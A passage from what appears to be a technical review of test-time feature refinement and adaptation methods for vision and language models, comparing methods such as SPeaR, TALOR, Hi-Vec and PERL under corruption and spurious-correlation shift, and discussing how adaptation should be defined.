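The method runs both reference models on the state h̃ₜ and takes the difference between their outputs, dₜ = f_good(h̃ₜ) − f_bad(h̃ₜ). This difference is the contrastive signal, computed without InfoNCE. An earlier method added a fixed multiple of dₜ to the state, but Malarkkan and colleagues found that its results depended on the step size, the choice of reference models and the wording of the question.

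TILR therefore restricts the correction to directions in which the two references differ consistently. Before deployment, it collects the differences on 200 unlabelled training questions and finds the main directions among them. If the columns of U are those directions, Π = UUᵀ is the projection onto them. The update is

hₜ = h̃ₜ + ηₜΠdₜ, with ηₜ = min(η_base γₜ², 1) and γₜ = ‖Πdₜ‖/(‖dₜ‖ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, suppose dₜ = (3, 4) and only the first direction is in the subspace. The projected difference is (3, 0), γₜ is 0.6, and with η_base = 0.5 the step size is 0.18, so the state moves by (0.54, 0). If dₜ lay almost entirely outside the subspace, the state would hardly move. TACT also looks for main directions, but it removes them, because there they represent changes that shouldn't matter.

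The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained separately for each task. Accuracy is in per cent, with standard errors:

| Task | No refinement | Unrestricted refinement | TILR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 26.61 ± 1.2 | 26.72 ± 1.1 | 27.67 ± 1.2 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 30.00 ± 0.8 | 31.50 ± 1.4 | 33.70 ± 1.4 |
| GSM-Plus (altered arithmetic) | 12.93 ± 0.3 | 13.46 ± 0.4 | 13.70 ± 0.3 |
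| GSM-Symbolic (altered arithmetic) | 10.86 ± 0.6 | 10.87 ± 0.5 | 11.72 ± 0.6 |
| ProsQA (deduction) | 88.50 ± 1.1 | 88.53 ± 0.4 | 90.4 ± 0.1 |
| ProntoQA (deduction) | 92.93 ± 1.2 | 93.46 ± 1.1 | 94.70 ± 0.1 |

TILR is ahead on every task, but its lead over unrestricted refinement is clearly larger than the standard errors only on ProsQA. Writing out the reasoning as text still did better on GSM8K, at 32.83%. The effect on consistency is clearer, as TILR gave the same answer about 11.4% more often on average than unrestricted refinement when Malarkkan and colleagues reworded the questions. Removing the learned directions and using the rest of the space lowered accuracy on five of the six tasks.

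These are reasoning tasks, and none of them tests a spurious correlation. A model that always answers by the background is perfectly consistent under rewording, so consistency isn't evidence of robustness to a misleading cue. Malarkkan and colleagues warn that errors built into the reference models may survive refinement. They pick the better reference by validation accuracy, which could make predictions worse if the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. For example, suppose the "better" model represents a waterbird on land as (1, −1) and the "worse" one as (0.9, −0.5). Adding the difference, (0.1, −0.5), increases the toy head's confidence that the bird is a landbird.

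Two other methods come close to contrastive refinement under spurious shift. The first, *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024), addresses spurious correlations, including the one in Waterbirds. It freezes CLIP's image encoder and trains only the projection layer after it, using training images that the model misclassified. A contrastive loss pulls each image's features towards the centre of its own class and away from the centres of the others. This training uses labels and happens before deployment, so it doesn't use the test inputs.

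Yang, Gu and Sun (2023), in *Generalized Semantic Segmentation by Self-Supervised Source Domain Projection and Multi-Level Contrastive Learning*, describe a system that labels every pixel of a street scene and keeps its weights fixed at test time. It first redraws the test image in the style of the training images, then adjusts the redrawn image to lower a contrastive loss between positions in the feature map. But this changes the features only indirectly, and the shift it addresses is a change in visual style.

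None of these methods refines features contrastively, with frozen weights, when a spurious correlation breaks. They therefore provide no direct evidence that this combination helps, and success with some of its parts doesn't show that they would all work together.

The toy example suggests one reason the combination is difficult. With one positive and one negative, and ignoring the scaling to length 1, a step that lowers InfoNCE moves the anchor's features along z⁺ − z⁻. For a waterbird on land, CNC's rule would choose a waterbird on water, (1, 1), as the positive and a landbird on land, (−1, −1), as the negative. Adding 0.3 to each of the anchor's features gives (1.3, −0.7), which raises the score from −0.5 to 0.25 and corrects the error. But choosing that pair requires knowing that the picture shows a waterbird. If the system uses the head's prediction, "landbird", and swaps the two examples,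 a step of the same size gives (0.7, −1.3) and lowers the score to −1.25.

A repainted copy of the test image, like those Yadav and colleagues use in training, would provide a positive example without a class label. The system would still need an instruction to keep the bird and repaint the rest.

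## Modules added to revise features

Many recent methods for revising features store the correction in a small added module and leave the original network unchanged, so removing the module restores the original model. Some methods insert the module untrained and adjust its parameters on the test inputs. Others train the module before deployment and then keep its parameters fixed, so each test input affects only its own feature vector.

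### Scaling and shifting channels

Dip and Etemad (2026), in *SPeaR*, use a very simple module. An image network works in stages, and each stage outputs a stack of channels, which are maps of how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the picture. SPeaR inserts a "steering primitive" at one or more boundaries between stages. For each channel c, the primitive multiplies every value by γ_c and adds β_c:

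z_c → γ_c z_c + β_c.

At first every γ is 1 and every β is 0, so the module does nothing. A ResNet-26 with one primitive near the input has only 64 γ and β values to adjust, while a vision transformer with 86 million weights has up to about 4,600.

For each batch of test inputs, SPeaR works as follows:

1. Predict the labels, using the module as earlier batches left it.
2. Compute H̄, the average entropy of the predictions divided by its maximum, log K, where K is the number of classes. If H̄ is below a threshold τ, skip the update.
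3. Otherwise, take a fixed number of gradient steps on γ and β to lower

L = λ_ent max(H̄ − τ, 0) + λ_div KL(p̄ ‖ uniform) + λ_anchor Σ_d λ_d (‖γ_d − 1‖² + ‖β_d‖²).

The first term makes predictions more confident until H̄ reaches τ. The second is a penalty that grows as p̄, the average prediction over the batch, concentrates on a few classes. The third pulls each primitive towards leaving the features unchanged, with a larger weight λ_d for primitives deeper in the network, where a small change affects the output more directly.

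The primitives carry over from batch to batch and, in one set of tests, from one type of corruption to the next without a reset. Because the network's own weights never change, a reset would only require setting γ back to 1 and β back to 0. In networks that normalise features with stored training statistics, SPeaR also blends those statistics with the current batch's, without overwriting the stored values.

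All the tests used corrupted images at the highest severity. The figures are error rates in per cent, with the best competing method in brackets:

| Test data | No adaptation | Batches of 4 | Batches of 16 | Batches of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.1 | 24.7 (29.7) | 19.2 (21.0) | 16.9 (17.8) |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.5 | 41.9 (48.3) | 34.3 (34.1) | 30.7 (31.2) |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 65.9 (77.9) | 60.9 (59.8) | 54.8 (56.2) |
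| ImageNet-C, vision transformer | 48.4 | 36.2 (34.7) | 31.1 (32.0) | 32.1 (36.1) |

SPeaR's advantage is usually largest with small batches. When Dip and Etemad ran all 15 corruptions in sequence, SPeaR performed almost the same as the best competing method on each dataset, for example 17.25% against 17.26% on CIFAR-10-C.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10-C with primitives at every boundary, the error was 20.63%, rising to 23.99% without the blended statistics. Removing the diversity term as well raised it to 58.72%, worse than no adaptation, because the entropy term alone pushed the model towards predicting a few classes. The ablation didn't include a run with blended statistics and no steering, so it doesn't show how much blending would achieve by itself.

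Primitives near the input worked best. This makes sense for corruption, since blur or low contrast changes the early channels similarly across the whole image, and later layers can use the corrected values. Placing primitives there is less promising for a misleading background, because early channels respond to edges and colours that birds and forests share, and one scale per channel adjusts both by the same factor.

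A primitive just before the head could in principle fix the toy example. Scaling a feature there has the same effect as scaling its weight in the head, so γ = (1, 0.2) would classify all four groups correctly. But SPeaR's objective moves γ in the wrong direction. In a batch with one bird from each group, the average prediction is 50% for each class, so the diversity term is zero. The anchor term is also zero at the start. H̄ is 0.67, so any threshold below that allows an update. A gradient step that lowers the average entropy moves γ from (1, 1) to about (1.03, 1.22). This increases the background's weight far more than the bird's, and lowers the score of the waterbird on land from −0.5 to −0.80.

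### Estimating a correction from each batch

*Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) introduces TALOR, a module between the feature extractor and the head that estimates a correction without gradients. A linear head responds strongly to changes in some directions of feature space and hardly at all to others. TALOR finds these directions with a singular value decomposition of the head's weight matrix and ranks them by how strongly the head responds. The strongest are the principal directions, and the rest are the tail.

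For each batch, TALOR scales every feature vector to length 1 and splits it into principal coordinates a and tail coordinates u. It then fits a regression that predicts a from u, and treats the predictable part as damage:

drift = μ_a + Rᵀ(u − μ_u).

Here μ_a and μ_u are averages and R holds the regression weights, all smoothed over successive batches. TALOR subtracts the drift from a, keeps u, restores the original length and passes the result to the unchanged head.

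The method assumes that a corruption moves both the principal and tail coordinates, and that the tail's movement can be used to gauge the corruption because the tail matters little for the class. Yang and colleagues tested part of this by comparing corrupted images with their clean originals. Restoring only the principal coordinates to their clean values closed 97.0% of the accuracy gap in a vision transformer. They acknowledge that the regression can also remove class information that is correlated with the tail.

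The main test mixed corrupted ImageNet pictures with an equal number from classes the model had never seen. The system had to classify the known pictures and flag the unknown ones. TALOR fits two versions of its regression, one weighted towards pictures that look known and one towards the rest. It raised accuracy on the known classes from 49.8% to 55.9%, and the AUROC for separating known and unknown pictures from 68.0% to 83.5%. UniEnt, the best competing method on the combined score, was slightly more accurate, at 56.7%, but had a lower AUROC, at 76.7%. TALOR ran 2.5 times as fast and used 12% as much GPU memory.

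When all the classes were known, TALOR again reached 55.9% on corrupted images, while EATA, which updates the network, reached 59.5%. TALOR improved less when the style of the images changed, rising from 42.9% to 45.7% on paintings and other renditions and from 45.8% to 49.0% on sketches.

None of these tests breaks a spurious correlation, and a toy calculation suggests that TALOR might have no effect when one breaks. In a balanced batch, the bird and background numbers both average zero, have equal spread and are uncorrelated, so any two perpendicular directions are also uncorrelated. A simpler variant that Yang and colleagues also tested, which uses a single regression, then has no drift to subtract and leaves every prediction unchanged.

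The correction also depends on which classes are in the batch. Using the regression weights without subtracting the averages raised accuracy only to 51.0%, so most of the gain depends on the subtraction. If a batch contained only waterbirds, the average would include the evidence for "waterbird", and subtracting it would remove what the head needs to classify them.

### Choosing between heads of different sizes

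Both methods so far use the same module for every batch. *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (Ambekar, Hasny and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hi-Vec, which replaces the single head with several and lets the system choose between them. In a ResNet-18, the smallest head uses only the first 8 numbers of the feature vector, the next uses the first 16, and so on up to all 512. Training minimises the sum of the heads' classification losses. The smaller heads should learn coarse, stable features and the larger ones finer detail, so different heads may suit different shifts.

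At test time, Hi-Vec processes each batch in four steps:

1. For each head, compute the gradient of the prediction entropy with respect to that head's weights, and choose the head with the smallest gradient.
2. Measure how far the chosen head's predictions agree with those of the others. If agreement is low, treat the batch as foreign and predict without updating.
3. Otherwise, update the chosen head and the feature extractor with an existing method such as SAR or DeYO.
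4. Merge the chosen head's new weights into the matching parts of similar heads.

Hi-Vec is therefore an add-on for methods that change the network, and it also requires control over the original training.

Hi-Vec is the only method in this section with reported tests on spurious shift. In those tests, choosing a head made SAR less harmful, but SAR still scored below the unadapted models. On Waterbirds, Hi-Vec raised SAR's worst-group accuracy from 53.41% to 55.61%, but without adaptation the network with several heads scored 60.31% and the ordinary model scored 64.90%. On ColoredMNIST, Hi-Vec raised SAR from 12.36% to 15.68%, while the two unadapted models scored 21.02% and 20.05%.

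DeYO did better, with its worst-group accuracy on ColoredMNIST rising from 67.39% to 68.62% when Hi-Vec was added. Ambekar and colleagues also report an improvement on Waterbirds. DeYO's test of object shape accounts for nearly all of the ColoredMNIST accuracy, and Hi-Vec's extra heads add about one point.

The rule for choosing a head gives one reason to expect little more. It favors a head with a small entropy gradient, which Ambekar and colleagues argue marks a head that already suits the data, but the gradient also shrinks when a head is confidently wrong. For example, two heads might both read the whole vector for the waterbird in front of a dense forest, (1, −3). A head with weights (1, 0) gives the right answer with 73% confidence. The toy head, (1, 1.5), gives the wrong answer with 97% confidence, and its gradient is only about half as large, so the rule would choose the toy head.

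Hi-Vec's gains were larger when the test stream included unrelated images. On CIFAR-10-C with images of noise mixed in, it raised the accuracy of STAMP, a method that stores reliable test samples, from 77.9% to 83.6%.

### Learning the correction in advance

The alternative is to learn how to correct features while labels are still available. An early example is Adaptive Risk Minimization, which Marvin Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. It has a context network f and a prediction network g. For a batch of K test inputs, f turns each input into a vector, and the average of these vectors summarises the batch:

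c = (1/K) Σ_k f(x_k).

The prediction for each input x is g(x, c), where c is a summary of the batch. Training draws each batch from a single domain, such as one person's handwriting, and adjusts both g and the network that produces c to make these predictions accurate. At test time, a new batch produces a new summary, but the weights stay fixed.

Such a summary could in principle reveal a spurious shift. Suppose f multiplied the toy bird number by the background number. The product is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't, so its average would be 0.90 over the Waterbirds training set and 0 over the balanced test set. The prediction network could learn to rely less on the background as this average fell, but only if it had labelled training domains in which the match rate varied.

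Rapid Network Adaptation, from 2023, uses an outside signal instead of a batch summary. For a depth-estimation network, the signal might be a few measured distances. According to Dip and Etemad, the method inserts adapters into a frozen network and trains a controller on labelled data to predict the adapters' settings from the signal in a single pass. The controller approximates the result of a series of gradient steps without running them. The method can respond to an error that the signal exposes, but measured distances would not reveal that a bird classifier relies on scenery.

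### Revising CLIP's features over several steps

Carnemolla, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *PERL*, apply one learned update repeatedly inside CLIP. CLIP's image and text encoders each pass a sequence of vectors, called tokens, through 12 blocks. One token's final value serves as the summary of the input. PERL keeps both encoders frozen and adds a small module φ to each:

1. Run the input through all 12 blocks to get the summary h⁽⁰⁾, and keep S, the tokens as they stood after block 7.
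2. Compute an extra token from the summary, z⁽¹⁾ = φ(h⁽⁰⁾).
3. Add the extra token to S, run blocks 8 to 12 again, and read the new summary h⁽¹⁾ from the same position as before.
4. Repeat with the same φ until there are four extra tokens, keeping the earlier ones each time.

The two modules have 6,402 parameters in total. Each φ compresses the summary to a single number and then expands that number into a token, so all the tokens it can produce lie on one line. The input determines only where on that line each token falls.

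Training makes one pass over 16 labelled images per class. It minimises the classification error plus a penalty for turning the image vector away from its original direction. No parameters change at test time.

After training on ImageNet, PERL raised accuracy on ImageNet from 66.73% to 70.26%. Average accuracy on four shifted variants, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, rose from 57.18% to 59.95%. The gain was smaller on the variants, so much of it probably comes from a better fit to ImageNet's classes rather than from correcting a shift. The evaluation did not include data in which a spurious correlation was broken.

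Carnemolla and colleagues also tracked how predictions changed at each step. Most of the gain in accuracy came at the first step, and performance levelled off after four. To measure drift, they computed the KL divergence between the prediction after each step and the original prediction. Predictions that were correct from the start and stayed correct drifted only a little, while those that went from wrong to correct drifted further with each step. In one example, the model's evidence moved gradually from regions that supported the wrong class to regions that supported the right one.

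Carnemolla and colleagues conclude that PERL makes stronger corrections where they are needed. The drift pattern is weak evidence for this, because a wrong prediction has to change to become correct, while one that stays correct may hardly change. Almost any update would therefore produce the same pattern. The comparison also omits images that went from correct to wrong, which would show how often revision does damage.

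A more revealing experiment gave PERL to one encoder at a time. The model trained on half of a dataset's classes and then faced both halves, and the score was the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, averaged over 11 datasets:

| Encoder with PERL | Trainable parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain CLIP) | 0 | 71.64 |
| Image only | about 4,000 | 71.72 |
| Text only | about 3,000 | 74.02 |
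| Both | about 6,000 | 74.79 |

Revising image features alone added less than a tenth of a point. Revising the text side added 2.38 points, but the text encoder takes only the class names as input, so its revised vectors are the same for every picture. A system could compute them once before deployment and use them as a new head. Per-picture revision, the part that resembles feature refinement, added a further 0.77 points.

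PERL's module also worked best in a different place from SPeaR's. Inserting PERL's tokens at the first layer lowered the score from 74.79 to 65.15. An early module can repair the low-level patterns that corruption disturbs, but PERL adjusts CLIP to a set of classes and seems to need features that already describe objects.

*Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (Hsu and Yao, 2026) describes ReLAR, which uses a learned rule to revise a language model's last hidden state before the model answers. ReLAR first compresses the hidden state into a short summary. One controller uses the summary to choose how many revision steps to take, from zero to three, and another chooses the direction and size of each step. A final layer mixes the result into the original hidden state. During training, the controllers receive a reward when a step makes the correct answer more probable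 and a small penalty for every step.

With Gemma-2B, a small language model, ReLAR answered 77.67% of biomedical questions correctly, compared with 58.10% for ordinary fine-tuning. Refinement with a fixed number of steps and no learned direction reached 73.01%. But ReLAR's training also updates the language model, at a lower learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the revision steps. The tests covered reasoning and writing tasks, not shifts in spurious correlations.

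### Costs and unfamiliar shifts

The methods make different demands on a running system:

| Method | What changes at test time besides the features | Reported cost | Uses other test inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPeaR | 64 to about 4,600 scales and shifts | Gradient steps on each batch it doesn't skip | Yes |
| TALOR | Averages and regression weights | 12% of UniEnt's GPU memory | Yes |
| Hi-Vec | Feature extractor and heads | 85 seconds with Tent, against 31 for Tent alone | Yes |
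| PERL | Nothing | 2.67 times the computation of each encoder | No |
| ReLAR | Nothing | 0.14 seconds per question, against 0.12 | No |

A method that trains few parameters can still need a lot of memory. SPeaR must backpropagate through every later layer to adjust a primitive near the input, even though those layers are frozen. TALOR, PERL and ReLAR avoid this because they only run the network forwards. PERL needs extra passes through the last five blocks, although caching the text vectors would remove the text encoder's share of these passes when the set of classes is fixed.

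Methods that learn from the test stream also depend on the other inputs in it. Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C was 19.45% with batches of 256 but 58.29% with batches of 4. SPeaR's error rose much less, from 16.93% to 24.70%. PERL and ReLAR process each input separately, so they can handle a single input and, like any episodic method, don't carry mistakes from one input to the next.

Some modules learn their update entirely from the training data, which is a weakness when the test data differ. PERL, trained on ImageNet, reached only 40.01% accuracy on satellite images, compared with 53.10% for MMRL, a method with over 800 times as many trainable parameters. Dafnis and Metaxas measured 42.01% for plain CLIP on satellite images, so PERL may even have slightly reduced accuracy there, though the two set-ups may differ. A module that adjusts itself on the test inputs can at least react to an unfamiliar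 shift, but whether this helps depends on the objective it optimizes.

In the toy example, an entropy step on balanced test birds raises the bird's scale γ by 0.03 and the background's by 0.22. A gradient step of the same size on the labelled Waterbirds training set raises the bird's scale by 0.10 and the background's by 0.06, because the background predicts the wrong label in the 240 mismatched pictures. Without those pictures, the labelled step raises the bird's scale by 0.08 and the background's by 0.11. A rule learned in advance can therefore favour the core feature, but only if the training data include cases where the cue fails.

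## What should count as adaptation

SPeaR and PERL both revise features at test time, but whether both of them adapt depends on the definition, and the literature offers several. SPeaR learns from the test inputs and keeps what it has learned, while PERL applies the same trained rule to every picture and retains nothing from one to the next.

### How the field draws the line

Xiao and Snoek define adaptation broadly in their survey. A method can adjust either the trained parameters or the representation of the test data, and the survey groups methods by whether they change the model, the inference, the normalisation, the sample or the prompt. Because Xiao and Snoek define adaptation by when it happens, revising one feature vector and then discarding it can count.

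Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, start from a wider category, test-time learning, and treat adaptation as the part of it concerned with robustness to shift. A system learns at test time if it updates some "writable state" using test inputs and then uses the updated state to make predictions:

φ⁺ = Update(φ; D, F).

Here φ is the state, D is the test inputs, and F is any feedback from users, tools or the environment. F may be empty. The state can be the weights, the normalisation statistics, an added module, a memory or the latent representation of a single input. The update can be a gradient step or a formula that involves no optimisation.

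Every network computes intermediate states from its input, so this definition needs a limit. Niu and colleagues exclude states that change as part of standard inference, such as the hidden states of a sequence model, unless the system explicitly optimises them or updates them using test-time feedback. ELaTTA clearly meets the definition because it searches for a feature vector with a low-entropy prediction. PERL is harder to place. It computes extra tokens from its own earlier output, which could count as feedback, but it has no signal for whether that output was good. On a literal reading of the definition, PERL does not learn at test time because its tokens belong to a predefined procedure.

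Niu and colleagues distinguish two types of adaptation, test-time training and fully test-time adaptation, by when the designer prepares the objective. Test-time training builds an auxiliary loss or a special architecture into the original training, as TTT++ and NC-TTT do. Fully test-time adaptation takes an existing model and constructs an objective from signals available at test time, as Tent and DeYO do. Energy-based adaptation fits neither type neatly because it needs special training but revises a feature vector and leaves the encoder unchanged.

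Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, describe adaptation as a set of parameters θ_t that evolves along the test stream. With X_t for the inputs that arrive at time t, their update is

p(θ_t | X₁, …, X_t) ∝ exp(−β ℓ(X_t; θ_t)) · p(θ_t | X₁, …, X_{t−1}),

where ℓ is an unlabelled loss such as entropy and β sets how strongly new inputs count. The first factor favours parameters that suit the current inputs, and the second carries over what earlier inputs taught. Corrales and Ríos Insua point out that most methods let X_t influence the parameters before they predict its labels, whereas standard online learning uses only past inputs. The parameters can also be new ones that did not exist during training, which would cover SPeaR's scales and shifts. A vector revised for one picture and then discarded fits less comfortably, although one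 could treat the revision as a parameter that starts afresh each time.

Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, set a much stricter requirement, but for a narrower notion that they call reasoning-time training. MMLA is their proposed architecture for systems that learn while in use. To qualify, a system must attempt a problem, receive feedback, change the state that generates its answers and attempt the same problem again, all before the problem is resolved. The later attempt must use the new state, and restoring the old state, with everything else held fixed, must change the probabilities of what the system does next. The later attempt need not be better, because Zou and Donz separate the question of whether the mechanism occurred from whether it helped.

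Zou and Donz classify a model that learns from one test item and applies the lesson to the next as doing test-time or continual adaptation, but not reasoning-time training. A system that updates its weights on a photograph and then classifies the same photograph might qualify as reasoning-time training, if its unlabelled loss counts as feedback and its first pass counts as an attempt. Zou and Donz have no experiment that demonstrates the effect, and they call their boundary "partly conventional".

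### Four possible criteria

These definitions mix several requirements that are easier to judge apart. Let f₀ be the trained model and x a test input.

- Parameter change: test inputs alter at least one stored value that the system uses to classify x.
- Test-time objective: the system evaluates an unlabelled loss E on x, or its gradient, and makes a change that lowers E.
- Carry-over: the change depends on the distribution of test inputs, not on x alone, and affects how the system handles later inputs.
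- Useful response: let A and B be two test sets with different shifts, and let f_A and f_B be the classifiers that the system ends up using on them. On A, f_A must be more accurate than both f₀ and f_B. On B, f_B must be more accurate than both f₀ and f_A.

Corrales and Ríos Insua describe test-time adaptation as adapting a model's parameters, and their equation includes carry-over between inputs. Niu and colleagues also accept methods that change no parameters and methods that reset after each input. They list optimising an objective as one of several kinds of update, so this report goes beyond the literature in requiring it. This report also proposes the useful-response criterion, which does not appear in any of these works. The criterion borrows the idea of swapping states from Zou and Donz but measures accuracy, which they deliberately leave out. "Accuracy" can mean worst-group accuracy,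 provided the tester chooses the measure beforehand.

Tent shows why the last criterion should be separate from the others. It changes parameters, lowers an objective on the test inputs and, in its online form, keeps the changes for later inputs. Yet it reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

According to Niu and colleagues, no theory guarantees in general that test-time adaptation helps. The original analysis of test-time training shows that a small step on the auxiliary loss also lowers the main loss if the gradients of the two losses align. Entropy fails this condition for the toy waterbird on land, because the feature change that lowers entropy is exactly opposite to the one that would lower the true classification loss.

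### Changing features and changing parameters

Feature refinement looks different in kind from updating a model, because the weights stay as they were. With a linear head, the difference is smaller than it looks. Adding a vector δ to the features gives

w·(z + δ) + b = w·z + (b + w·δ).

Editing the features by δ gives the same score as leaving them unchanged and changing the head's constant from b to b + w·δ, so the edit acts as an input-specific bias. For the waterbird on land, (1, −1), the edit δ = (0, 1) removes the background and raises the score from −0.5 to 1. A head with the constant 1.5 instead of 0 gives the unedited picture the same score.

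The shift δ = (1.5, 0) also corrects the prediction, but it leaves the background unchanged and exaggerates the bird. A corrected prediction therefore doesn't prove that a method removed the misleading feature. Checking this requires looking at the revised vector.

A similar identity holds for projections. An orthogonal projection P is a symmetric matrix, so

w·(Pz) = (Pw)·z.

Applying P to the features and keeping the head w gives the same scores as keeping the original features and applying P to w. For example, if P deletes the background number, then Pw is (1, 0), which gives that number no weight.

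Both identities concern the score of one picture and leave open what happens to the next. If the system keeps the constant of 1.5 that fixed the waterbird on land, a landbird on water scores 2 instead of 0.5, so the error gets worse. Feature refinement would have chosen a new edit for that bird, ideally (0, −1), which corresponds to a constant of −1.5. If a projection P stays the same for every picture, the designer can store Pw as a new head before deployment and never run the projection. If the system estimates a new direction for each picture, as TACT does, it in effect uses a different head for each picture, and in general no single linear head can replace them.

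The comparison also runs the other way. Any update to the feature extractor's weights amounts, for a single picture, to adding

δ = e_new(x) − e_old(x).

The new weights then fix the value of δ for every other picture as well.

Methods with equal scores can require very different amounts of compute and memory. Changing the last feature vector or the head's constant requires no gradients through the extractor, but producing the same δ by updating weights deep in the network does. For one vision transformer, ViT-Base, Niu and colleagues report 5,165 MB of memory for Tent and 832 MB for prediction alone. However, a system can reuse a stored change on thousands of inputs, whereas a method that revises each vector separately has to repeat the computation for every input.

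Nonlinear layers limit how far an edit can move through the network. Suppose the background number passes through a unit that outputs max(z₂, 0) before it reaches the head. Adding 1 to z₂ then changes the unit's output by 0 for a land background, where z₂ goes from −1 to 0, but by 1 for a water background, where it goes from 1 to 2. No single change to the head's constant has both effects. The edit is still equivalent to a parameter change one layer earlier, since max(z₂ + 1, 0) is the same unit with a different constant. For any linear layer Az + c,

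A(z + δ) + c = Az + (c + Aδ) and A(Pz) = (AP)z,

whatever nonlinearity comes afterwards.

Even this requires all of z to pass through that layer, which doesn't happen in a ResNet. Each ResNet block adds its output to its own input, so part of an edit would bypass the layer whose constant was meant to absorb it. Convolutional layers also use the same constant at every position in the picture, so changing their constants can't reproduce an edit confined to the sky.

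Parameter change is therefore a poor criterion for adaptation. For a single prediction, whether parameters change often depends on where the engineer chose to implement the correction. The important differences are how long the correction lasts, which other inputs it affects, and what resources it requires.

### Hard cases

| Case | Parameter change | Test-time objective | Carry-over | Useful response to spurious shift |
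|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deeper network | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed learned rule (PERL) | No | No | No | No |
| Projection estimated from one input | No | Arguably | No | No |
| Re-estimated normalisation statistics | Yes, if statistics count as parameters | No | Yes, with a running average | Only if channels mix cue and core feature |
| Re-estimated label frequencies | Yes, if frequencies count as parameters | Yes, over the test set | Yes | Only if estimated jointly with the cue |
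| Causal Fine-Tuning | No | No | No, if it averages over training texts | No, on the same condition |
| HSFM | No | No | No | No |

Any definition of adaptation has to exclude networks that are merely deeper, which is surprisingly hard. Each block of a ResNet computes a correction r(z) and outputs z + r(z), so a definition such as "revises its features in several steps before predicting" also describes an ordinary ResNet-50.

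An objective doesn't always distinguish adaptation from a fixed computation. In the toy example's gradual revision, each gradient step left the bird number alone and multiplied the background number by 0.8. A fixed linear layer with weights 1 and 0.8 does the same thing, so nobody could tell from the outputs alone whether the system had minimised an objective or had one more layer.

Zou and Donz prove more generally that, over a finite number of steps, a fixed rule that reads the whole history can reproduce the output probabilities of any adaptive system, although the rule may be exponentially large. They therefore insist on inspecting and swapping the system's state instead of inferring learning from a transcript. Niu and colleagues' survey also includes a borderline design, the TTT-Layer, in which the hidden state of a sequence model is itself a small model that takes one gradient step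 on a reconstruction loss as each token arrives. They count this as test-time learning and an ordinary hidden state as inference, though both are parts of a forward pass that the designer fixed in advance. The test-time objective is a criterion for classifying procedures, and a procedure with such an objective can compute the same function as one without it.

PERL belongs with the deeper network, because its four repetitions written out in sequence form a longer network that reuses some of its weights. It evaluates no loss on the test input, and it processes a picture the same way whatever came before. A rule learned in advance could still meet the objective criterion for adaptation if it received the gradient of a test loss. Adaptive Risk Minimization also keeps its weights fixed, but it uses a summary of the whole batch, so the same picture can get different answers in different batches.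 It lacks carry-over only because it discards the summary afterwards.

Whether a projection counts as adaptation depends on how its direction is chosen. If the designer picks the direction before deployment, the system measures nothing at test time, and the projection is just a new head. TACT instead makes altered copies of the input and removes the directions in which their features vary most. In the earlier example of the waterbird on land, the squared deviations of the original and its three copies from their average add up to 2.15 before the projection and 0 after it. This can be described as lowering an objective, the spread between the copies, with a formula instead of gradient steps. It would be odd not to count it as adaptation when gradient steps that reached the same answer would qualify.

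Normalisation statistics show that a system can respond to test data with no objective at all. A normalisation layer rescales each channel c by

z_c → (z_c − μ_c)/σ_c,

usually followed by a learned scale and shift. In batch normalisation, the mean μ_c and the spread σ_c normally come from training. The simplest adaptation method replaces them with values computed from the test inputs. Xiao and Snoek, Niu and colleagues, and Corrales and Ríos Insua all include changes to normalisation in their accounts of test-time adaptation, and a criterion that excluded it would be at odds with how the field uses the word.

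This kind of adaptation can correct for fog, which shifts the channels of every picture in a similar way. But a cue can break without changing the channel statistics. Suppose two toy test sets are each half waterbirds and half landbirds, with every bird on its usual background in the first set and on the opposite one in the second. The bird number and the background number each have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 in both sets, so the statistics are identical even though the cue is always right in the first set and always wrong in the second. Real channels don't separate bird from background so cleanly. A channel containing the sum of the two numbers would be 2 or −2 in the first set and always 0 in the second, so its spread would reveal the change, but rescaling it might not help.

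Re-estimated label frequencies bring the first identity back in another form. With two classes, adjusting the prediction for a new share of waterbirds adds the same constant to every score:

log(π_test/(1 − π_test)) − log(π_train/(1 − π_train)),

where π is the share of waterbirds. That share is 23% in the Waterbirds training set. If it were 50% at test time, the constant would be about 1.2. No feature changes and no weight in the extractor changes, yet the system has learned something about the test distribution and applies it to every input. By Niu and colleagues' definition this should count, since the estimated frequency is a stored statistic. Estimating it by expectation-maximisation also has an objective, because the procedure raises the likelihood of the test inputs.

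But a constant applied equally to every picture cannot distinguish backgrounds. In the toy example, it corrects the prediction for the waterbird on land, which now scores 0.7, but makes the wrong prediction for the landbird on water more confident, at 1.7. To respond to a broken cue, the system has to estimate how often each label occurs with each cue, as Sun and colleagues' method does. Of the results described so far, that method's gains over models that ignored the cue come closest to meeting the useful-response criterion under spurious shift.

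### Two methods that do their work before deployment

A method's name or vocabulary can suggest that it does more at test time than it actually does. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) addresses a spurious correlation in text, with an example in which most training reviews from Amazon are positive and most from Yelp are negative, and the pattern reverses at test time. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a language model to recognise the platform.

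Causal Fine-Tuning compares two representations of each text, one from the original pretrained model and one from a copy that it fine-tunes on the labelled reviews. It learns to extract what the two have in common, C, which should stay stable when the platform changes. It also extracts local features Φ from the early layers by cutting the text into ten patches and averaging the word vectors within each one. The prediction is

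p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | Φ′, C) p(Φ′ | x′) p(x′),

where the sum runs over other texts x′ and their local features Φ′. The notation do(x) means setting the text by intervention, which cuts its link to hidden influences such as the platform. In effect, the classifier combines the stable content of the current review with the surface features of many other reviews and averages the results. Matton and colleagues do something similar by editing the text itself.

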